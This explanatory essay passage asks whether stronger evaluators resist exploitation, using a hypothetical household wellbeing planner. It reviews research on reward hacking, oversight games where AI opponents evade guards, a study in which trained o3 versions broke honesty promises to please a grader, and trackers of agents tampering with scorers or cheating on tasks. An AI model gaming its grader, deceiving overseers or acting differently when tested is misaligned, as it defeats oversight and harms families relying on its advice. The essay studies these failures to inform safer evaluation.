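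The findings on reasoning effort have the same problem. The team trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge to write about 43, 200 and 980 tokens of reasoning per answer, where a token is a word or part of one. With longer reasoning, agreement with the gold evaluator rose from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3, and policies trained against the longer-reasoning judges got higher gold scores. Longer reasoning made the judge match the gold evaluator more closely, but it is unclear whether it also made the judge better at recognizing good answers, because the gold evaluator gave its highest scores to bad ones.

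The researchers discovered the problem quickly because anyone can see that refusing to write a harmless essay is a poor answer. Suppose the company trained a small wellbeing evaluator to imitate a large one's reasoning, then used the large one to check the planner's progress. If both evaluators gave high scores to plans containing the same bad argument for taking on debt, every measurement would improve, and a person reading the plans might find the argument convincing too.

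### Rating the overseer and its opponent

Liu and colleagues varied the judge much more than the policy. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how performance changes with general ability on both sides. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to keep oversight working and an opponent tries to defeat it. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role, because a model that is good at deceiving may be poor at detecting deception.

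The Elo system comes from chess. If the guard's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the guard's expected chance of winning is

p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 1/(1 + 1/10), or 10 wins in 11.

The researchers measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill in each role to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play the role at all, then rise linearly with general ability, then level off when further ability no longer helps. The slope of the rising section is the number of rating points a model gains in a role for each extra point of general ability.

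Debate gave the most encouraging trends. Two models argued for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a third, the guard, chose between them without seeing the source material. More capable guards chose correctly more often. More capable debaters were about as easy to judge as weaker ones, which Engels and colleagues attribute to the adversarial design. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, neither the guards' nor the debaters' ratings changed much with capability.

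The other games were Mafia, a party game with hidden roles; Backdoor Code, in which the guard looks for faults hidden in a program; and Wargames, a role-played simulation set at an AI company. The success rate in the table is the guard's estimated chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points above it in general ability.

| Game | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Success rate |
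|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises, and faster than the opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

A judge picking a side at random in Debate would be right half the time, so a 51.7% success rate is barely better than guessing. Wargames has the lowest success rate of the four games even though its slopes favor the guard. This can happen because a side with a favorable slope may still be behind.

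In a made-up example of how slopes matter, a wellbeing evaluator gains half a rating point for each point of general ability, its planner gains a full point, and the evaluator starts 400 rating points ahead. If both improve by 400 points of general ability, the evaluator's lead shrinks to 200 and its chance of winning falls from 91% to 76%. After another 400, they are level. If the slopes were swapped, the lead would grow to 600 and then 800. Building both from the same model, as some researchers propose, therefore helps only if judging gains at least as much as planning when the model improves.

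### Overseeing in stages

The success rates in the table assume that the guard can work up to the target in stages, all of which have to succeed, as in iterated amplification.

Suppose each role gains one rating point per point of general ability, and a guard has an 800-point lead over an opponent of equal general ability. The target is 800 points more capable than the guard. If the guard oversees the target in a single step, it has no lead and the chance of success is 50%. With two stages of 400 points each, the guard has a 400-point lead at both, and the chance that both succeed is 83%. Five stages give the best result, 88%. With ten, the chance falls to 85%, because each stage is only slightly more likely to succeed and twice as many can fail.

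Without an advantage at equal ability, a guard facing a target 400 points more capable succeeds 9% of the time in one step and 6% in two. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is best when the guard has no such advantage and the two slopes are equal. Training in small steps can therefore preserve an advantage that judging already has, but can't create one.

### Winning ten times in a row

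An evaluator with a large advantage in each contest is still likely to lose at least one if there are many. With a 400-point lead, it wins 10 contests in 11, but its chance of winning ten independent contests in a row is (10/11)^10, or about 39%. After seven contests, the chance that the optimizer has won at least once is already nearly 50%.

To have a 90% chance of winning all ten contests, the evaluator would need a lead of about 790 points. It would need about 1,190 for a hundred contests and about 1,590 for a thousand, or roughly 400 more points for each tenfold increase. A 400-point lead gives about a 91% chance of winning a single contest.

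Real contests between a planner and its evaluator aren't independent. If the outcomes depended entirely on whether the evaluator had one particular blind spot, the evaluator would have a 91% chance of winning all ten and a 9% chance of losing all ten. Its chance of winning all ten would be much higher than the 39% for independent contests, but if it failed once, it would fail every time. That is probably worse than occasional failures for the household planner, which may give the same kind of advice to thousands of families.

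Engels and colleagues were mainly thinking of permanent loss of control over an AI system, which one failure can cause. A single poor household plan can usually be reversed.

Their opponents also followed written instructions to defeat oversight and had not been trained against a particular guard. Liu and colleagues' policies improved suddenly after many hundreds of training steps, so an opponent's rating before such training could badly understate how well it would do afterwards.

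### Larger policies under a faulty reward

A stronger optimizer can get better at finding exploits or at doing the task well, and experiments disagree about which happens more. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, tested agents with faulty rewards in four settings, including traffic control and blood-glucose regulation. The experiments varied the agents' size and training time, the precision of their actions and the quality of their observations. More capable agents often earned more reward while doing worse by the true standard. In some cases, true performance dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, so tests on weaker agents would have given little warning.

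*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in models that answer questions about pictures. The models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, had to answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones. One reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly favored refusing. A second also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added a keyword check for whether the answer mentioned what was in the picture. A model with 235 billion parameters then judged how often each trained model exploited its reward.

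| Policy's parameters | Form only | With reference answers | With reference answers and picture keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger policies exploited every version of the reward less. But under the first reward, the improvement with size nearly stopped between 8 and 32 billion parameters, and training still made 54.9% of the largest model's answers worse. When the reward used reference answers, average quality improved, but 26.4% of the largest model's answers got worse. Similarly, a company that tracked only its customers' average wellbeing would miss the families whose wellbeing fell.

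Together, better rewards and larger policies reduced exploitation, so a company gets more from a good evaluator if the planner is also competent. But adding a check for picture keywords raised the exploitation rate at every policy size, because a policy could mention the right objects without using them in its answer. Similarly, an evaluator that rewards any mention of friendship in a plan could be worse than one that ignores friendship. When a capable model checked the evidence on a separate task about charts, the rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

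Ambiguous questions also made exploitation more common. With reference answers, the largest policy's exploitation rate rose from 11.9% to 15.8% on cases near the boundary between harmless and dangerous. Judging whether a year was good involves many such boundaries, and the location of most of them is unknown.

The difference from the 2022 result probably reflects the task more than a general law about size. Pan and colleagues' agents started with little skill, and some exploits required skill that only the stronger agents had. The models in the picture experiments already knew how to answer questions. Refusing everything takes no skill, so even the smallest model could exploit the reward, while a larger one had more to gain from answering properly. Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy was no better at exploiting a reward model fits this explanation, though they tested only two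 sizes.

If that is right, a larger planner helps when exploits are easy to find and honest work is hard. It may hurt when exploits are hard to find and the planner already does about as well as its honest options allow. In that case, results from weaker planners could look reassuring until a planner could find the exploits.

The training method mattered too. Yao and colleagues ran a stress test that heavily rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalized everything else. Under one training algorithm, the exploitation rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. Under another, it stayed at 67% to 68% at every size tested. Two developers with the same model and evaluator could therefore see different trends if they used different training algorithms.

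### Learning to please the grader

These exploitation rates don't show whether a policy is aiming at the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests for this by changing what a model believes about its grader.

Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that had included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task, while company leaders prefer honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Stating the grader's preference in the instructions would have been less informative, because a capable model might recognize the test and change its behavior.

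Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Training had made the later version's honesty depend on what it thought would score well. It broke fewer promises than the early version if it believed that the grader valued honesty, and far more if it believed the opposite.

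The researchers saw a similar trend in 14 coding tests, where the documents described the grader as disagreeing with users or developers about style, such as which quotation marks to use. On average, later versions sided more with the grader. The models' choices changed comparatively little when the documents described a disagreement between two other parties. The strength of the trend varied from test to test, and the run left out the safety training that a released model would receive.

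Højmark and colleagues also compared the standard gpt-oss-120b with copies that had learned to cheat on tests. On average, the standard model shifted its behavior towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points, and the copies shifted theirs by 86. Rewarding one kind of exploit can apparently make a model more responsive to graders in general.

In this run, at least, training pushed the planner toward aiming at the score, which is evidence in the dispute over whether a planner could learn to want good years without doing so. The result also suggests a faster way to exploit an evaluator. A planner that cares about its score could read a published description of the evaluator, learn that it overrates the seaside, and send families there without having to discover this by trial and error.

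### Why the habit spreads

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if the reward criteria don't include it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a trait. If z measures the trait and w measures success, the average of z changes in one round by Cov(w, z) divided by the average of w. A trait spreads if it tends to occur in successful attempts, whatever caused the success.

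Suppose 10% of a planner's attempts include reasoning about what the evaluator rates highly, and those attempts earn 10% more reward than the rest. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the share rises to 10.9% after one round, passes 50% after about 23 rounds and reaches 93% after 50. In the paper's simulated training runs, the equation predicted changes in traits very closely. A trait that never appeared in an attempt could not spread, however useful it would have been.

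In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed a mathematical framework for how traits spread during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as trying to please the grader. An earlier simplified model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant even if the AI was initially very unlikely to reason that way.

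Varied training may favor a habit of working out what the grader wants over tricks that work on only one kind of task. If 1,000 rounds of training are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind gets about 100 rounds of reinforcement, compared with one round if they are spread over a thousand kinds. The habit can be rewarded in every round in both cases. Developers want varied training because it produces more generally capable models, so they may be encouraging this habit as a side effect. A planner that advises on jobs, housing, savings and care would have fewer chances to learn a trick specific to housing than one trained only on housing, but just as many to learn about its evaluator.

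### Ability without the tendency

A strong model may also be able to cheat but rarely do it. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating in the tracker covers tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Each model's rate is an average over 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant.

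OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Ability alone can't explain differences this large, since a leading model could surely have found many of the shortcuts that weaker models took.

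Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 support the same conclusion. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that all five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1%. The institute concluded that cheating depends heavily on a model's training, including alignment training, as well as on its capabilities. It treats its rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that counted the attempts may have missed some. The tasks and models differ from Gray Swan's, so the two sets of rates don't show a trend over time.

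A low exploitation rate is a good sign when choosing a model to build a planner from, but it is weak evidence that the evaluator is robust. Suppose one planner can find an exploit in 10% of cases and uses half of those it finds, so it exploits the evaluator 5% of the time. A much stronger planner can find one in 80% of cases but uses only a twentieth of them, so its rate is 4%, even though the evaluator is far more exposed to it. If later training made the stronger planner use half of the exploits it finds, its rate would rise to 40%.

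The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that more capable models could cheat in ways that do more harm and are harder to detect, even if they cheat no more often. In December 2026 the institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested, and OpenAI acknowledges that this has already affected some alignment evaluations.

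Repetition matters, as it did for the Elo ratings. If each run had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, there would be a 55% chance of at least one case in a hundred runs. Training a planner takes many thousands of runs and reinforces any exploit that increases reward, so a low initial rate of cheating may rise.

A company would therefore need to measure the planner's ability to exploit the evaluator separately from its tendency to do so. Watching the planner do ordinary work shows how often it exploits the evaluator now. To find out how often it could, the company would have to train a copy of the planner to fool the evaluator.

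## Tests of evaluators built to judge human wellbeing

KataGo judges board positions, and the classifiers and reward models in the scaling studies judge photos, emails and chatbot answers. A few teams have built evaluators for wellbeing itself, or for whether an AI system's advice supports it. Nearly all of their tests use fixed examples, so they measure average accuracy and reveal little about the errors an optimizer would find.

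### Scenarios and short videos

Hendrycks and colleagues compared several language models on their ranked pairs of scenarios. They built the harder of their two test sets by adversarial filtration, which keeps examples that trial models tend to get wrong. They did not use an optimizer to search for the errors of the particular model being tested.

| Model | Parameters | Ordinary pairs | Filtered pairs |
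|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 73% | 45% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 75% | 49% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 80% | 63% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | about 230 million | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-3, shown only a few examples | 175 billion | 74% | 65% |

All five models date from 2018 to 2020, so their scores are outdated, but the pattern is still interesting. Tripling the size of BERT added four points on the filtered pairs. RoBERTa-large is hardly bigger than BERT-large but was trained on about ten times as much text, and it scored 14 points higher. GPT-3 lost only nine points between the two sets, while BERT-base lost 28. Broad training seems to help most on the hard cases. Part of the effect may come from the filter, since pairs filtered using one kind of model are hardest for similar models.

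General knowledge helped with video too. Mazeika and colleagues trained a video model from scratch to judge which of two clips was more pleasant, and it was right about 63% of the time. A copy first trained to recognize human actions in other clips was right 87% of the time. When the models had to rank three or four clips, the best one got the whole order right only 45% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. These lists were far shorter than the hundreds of options a planner's evaluator has to compare.

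The labels come from workers, most of them in the United States, who were asked which clip they thought other workers would find more pleasant. The clips last about 14 seconds on average. A perfect score would therefore mean only that an evaluator can predict people's guesses about majority taste in short clips. Mazeika and colleagues discourage using the labels in deployed systems.

Neither team trained an optimizer against its evaluator, but Mazeika and colleagues mention a 2021 project that used wellbeing scores to steer agents through text environments.

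### Language models as judges of flourishing

Newer evaluators of wellbeing are mostly LLM judges with a list of criteria. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 language models on 1,229 questions about seven parts of life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. About 69% of the questions had a fixed right answer. The rest asked for advice, and judges such as GPT-4o mini were each told to act as an expert on one part of life and score the replies.

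The judges checked each reply against 25 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the advice was actionable. The weighted total can range from −103 to 32.5. The benchmark sets negative totals to zero and multiplies the others by 100/32.5, so a useless reply and a dangerous one can both score zero. An evaluator that scores them the same would not steer a planner toward the useless reply over the dangerous one.

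The judges also gave strong and weak models similar scores. On the finance questions with fixed answers, OpenAI's o3 got 94% right and Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, got 26%. On requests for financial advice, the judges gave them 89 and 78. That 11-point gap was the largest in any of the seven areas, and on happiness the small model scored two points higher. The small model's advice may have been nearly as good, since it takes little knowledge to suggest a monthly budget. But the judges may have been rewarding advice that sounded sensible, in which case a planner trained against them would get little reward for knowing the subject. Hilliard and colleagues had not yet compared the judges with human experts, and they didn't track whether the advice helped anyone.

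*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from December 2025 on a revised version of the test. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 led with 85, GPT-5.2 got 83 and Claude Opus 4.5 got 79. The original paper's target, which its authors call somewhat arbitrary, was 90. Most of the rise from the earlier best, o3's 72, probably comes from changes to the test, since o3 itself got 84 on the new version and GPT-4o mini went from 53 to 65. The revision dropped a third of the questions and had the judges score a much larger share of the rest. In both versions the models only answered questions, and nobody trained them to score well.

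HumaneBench, from the group Building Humane Technology, tests chatbots under some pressure. Rumage (2025), in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*, reports that most of them behaved safely by default but were easy to steer into harmful replies. According to the news site ForkLog, 67% of the 15 models began acting harmfully after a simple prompt to ignore human interests. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave safely.

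All Global News' *AI Benchmark* lists the judges as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them are also among the four models that held up under pressure, so they helped to grade themselves. The team first scored some replies by hand to check the judges, which may have caught any favoritism, but a judge that wasn't also being tested would be more convincing. The test put pressure on the chatbots, but an LLM judge is the same kind of model, so a sentence planted in a household plan might sway an evaluator in the same way.

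Checks on evaluators are uncommon. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* cites a review that found statistical testing in only 16% of 445 language-model benchmarks. ImpactBench takes measures proposed by clinicians, teachers and other experts and puts each one through human review and reliability checks. Those checks can show that a measure gives stable results on ordinary replies, but not whether it stays reliable when developers train a model to score highly on it.

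### The experiment these projects leave out

None of these projects ran a direct test, which would mean training planners of several strengths against wellbeing evaluators of several sizes, then having people judge the plans, ideally after living with them.

A cheaper version of the test could follow Gao and colleagues' design and use a very large wellbeing evaluator as the gold standard. This would show how fast the smaller evaluators' own mistakes decrease with size, but not how many mistakes all the evaluators share. For wellbeing, those shared mistakes may matter most.

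### How wellbeing differs from Go, classification and preference scoring

Without that experiment, the evidence about wellbeing evaluators has to come from evaluators of other things, and the conditions differ.

| What the evaluator judges | What settles the right answer | When an error shows | Do people agree on the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go positions | The rules | By the end of the game | Always |
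| Photos and spam | Someone who looks at the original | At once | Nearly always |
| Chatbot answers | More raters, or a gold model | Usually within minutes | Often |
| Wellbeing | Nothing that everyone accepts | After months or decades | Mainly in clear-cut cases |

The negative result from Go applies fairly well to wellbeing evaluators. If great strength doesn't guarantee robustness in a game with exact rules and a definite outcome, there is little reason to expect it to do so in judging wellbeing, which has neither.

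The encouraging results from classifiers apply less well to wellbeing evaluators. In adversarial training on spam, every attack came with a label automatically. Rewritten household plans don't come with labels, so the exact exponents from those experiments probably have little bearing on wellbeing.

The reward-model experiments are the closest match to the household planner, because its evaluator is a reward model. Larger reward models withstood more optimization, and some of that benefit should carry over to the planner. But the experiments treated the gold evaluator's scores as the truth, so they don't measure how far the labels themselves can be from true value.

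### Errors that come from the labels

We can separate the two kinds of error. Let S be the evaluator's score for a plan, L the average label that a very large number of raters would give it, and V its true value. Then

S − V = (S − L) + (L − V).

A larger or better-trained evaluator shrinks the first term. The second term depends on the raters and the question they answered, so it stays the same however well the evaluator predicts their answers.

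Suppose true value has a standard deviation of 1, and the two errors are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 1 for the evaluator's own error and 0.5 for the labels'. The highest-scoring of a thousand plans then has an expected true value of 2.16. If the evaluator learned to predict the labels perfectly, this would rise to 2.90, still short of the 3.24 that perfect labels would allow. If the label errors were heavy-tailed, the shortfall could be far greater.

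Labels can be wrong because the raters misjudged the facts or because people disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is pleasure. Others think it is getting what one wants, and still others think some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The scenario and video datasets measure pleasantness, which Mazeika and colleagues defend as "the least contentious intrinsic good". The flourishing benchmarks use a list of goods.

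The choice of criteria can change both scores and rankings. Skytland and colleagues scored 20 models on the same questions twice, first by general criteria and then by Christian ones. The average fell from 78 to 61. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 went from first place to a tie for eighth, and Qwen3 moved to the top. In one example, someone asks how to forgive a close friend, and two replies encourage forgiveness and say that it need not mean reconciling. The reply that presents forgiveness as a way to heal scores well by the general criteria and badly by the Christian ones. The other reply, which cites Scripture and suggests prayer, does better by the Christian criteria.

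The 17-point drop probably overstates the disagreement about people's lives, since the Christian criteria partly reward religious language. A planner could exploit that by adding a Bible verse to every plan. Even a more capable judge would only apply each standard more consistently, and the company would still have to choose which standard to use.

Even people who start from the same list of goods have to decide what to add or remove and how to combine the entries. Tyler VanderWeele, whose research the flourishing benchmark draws on, regards religious community as a path to flourishing rather than a component of it, but the benchmark added faith. Without that addition, o3's overall score in 2025 would have been about 78 instead of 72.

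The benchmark combines its seven scores with a geometric mean, so a low score in any one area pulls the total down sharply. Suppose one plan earns a family 90 in six areas and 10 in relationships, and another earns 70 in all seven. An ordinary average ranks the first plan higher, 79 to 70, while the geometric mean ranks the second higher, 70 to 66. Using the geometric mean makes it harder for a planner to sacrifice one measured area for the others, but there is still no record that a larger model could check to find out which family had the better year.

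Some disagreement among raters is easier to deal with. One family would love a quiet village and another would be lonely there, so raters who know neither family will give conflicting answers that may all be reasonable. An evaluator that knew the family could do better than any average of those answers. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al.) lists learning the values of individual people as a research goal.

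They also suggest building systems that can reason about values at an expert level and find flaws in the objectives that people write down. If that worked, greater capability might reduce even the disagreement between theories. But developers would have to tell sound arguments about the good life from merely persuasive ones, and they would have nothing like the final score of a game to check against.

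### Harms that appear years later

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that people are bad at forecasting their own wellbeing, that they adapt quickly to changes in their lives, and that what feels good now often conflicts with what is good later. Someone rating a job with a bigger salary and a longer commute may picture the first month's pay and overlook what the drive will be like years later. An evaluator trained on such ratings would learn the same mistake, and a larger evaluator would learn it more accurately.

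But this mistake is factual, so better data can correct it. The Global Flourishing Study is following about 200,000 people in 22 countries over several years. A developer could train an evaluator partly on how people's lives turned out instead of on how raters imagined them.

Hilliard and colleagues quote the study's finding that life satisfaction and happiness are, on average, highest among people who are older, married or retired, or who attend religious services more than once a week. A planner rewarded for matching that pattern might recommend marriage and early retirement to everyone. But happier people may be more likely to marry, and people who can afford to retire are often financially comfortable already. Greater capability should help a good deal here, since a knowledgeable evaluator would allow for these explanations. Trials that randomly assign some families to a plan could also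 settle a few of the questions.

It helps less with effects that nobody has observed yet. Data on people who retired thirty years ago describe a different economy, and a developer who waits thirty years for results can't use them to correct a planner in use now. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that optimizing over long periods leaves developers less able to test their systems quickly.

### Whether a knowledgeable evaluator would spot a counterfeit

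People who disagree about what makes a life best often agree about what makes it bad. Hunger, untreated illness and unwanted loneliness make a life worse on almost any theory of wellbeing. In Skytland and colleagues' comparison, switching to the Christian criteria lowered the models' scores by 31 points on faith and 21 on happiness, but only 11 on relationships and 5 on health. An evaluator therefore doesn't need the right theory to reject a plan that leaves a family destitute, and rejecting such plans would prevent much of the worst harm.

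A language model is also better prepared for this than KataGo was for rings. KataGo learned only from its own games, where rings were rare. Language models were trained on a vast number of accounts of marriages, debts, illnesses and moves, including many by people whose lives looked enviable from outside. RoBERTa-large rated the death of everyone on Earth above a car accident, and it is hard to imagine a leading model of 2026 doing the same. If the remaining errors are small, even a planner that searches hard for them can't do much damage by exploiting them.

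The gains from broad training on the scenarios and videos give this argument some support. Its weak point is the assumption that a model that can tell good treatment from bad will judge accordingly. The chatbots in HumaneBench evidently could tell the difference, since they behaved acceptably by default, but a short instruction made most of them act otherwise. The gold evaluator was also a capable model, yet it praised unhelpful refusals despite explicit warnings about the trick.

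Even if an evaluator rejected every obvious imitation of wellbeing, the planner could still search for subtler ones. It might find a job that pays well, suits both parents and seems to give the family a good year in every respect, but makes the parents less close to their children, a loss nobody notices until the children have grown up.
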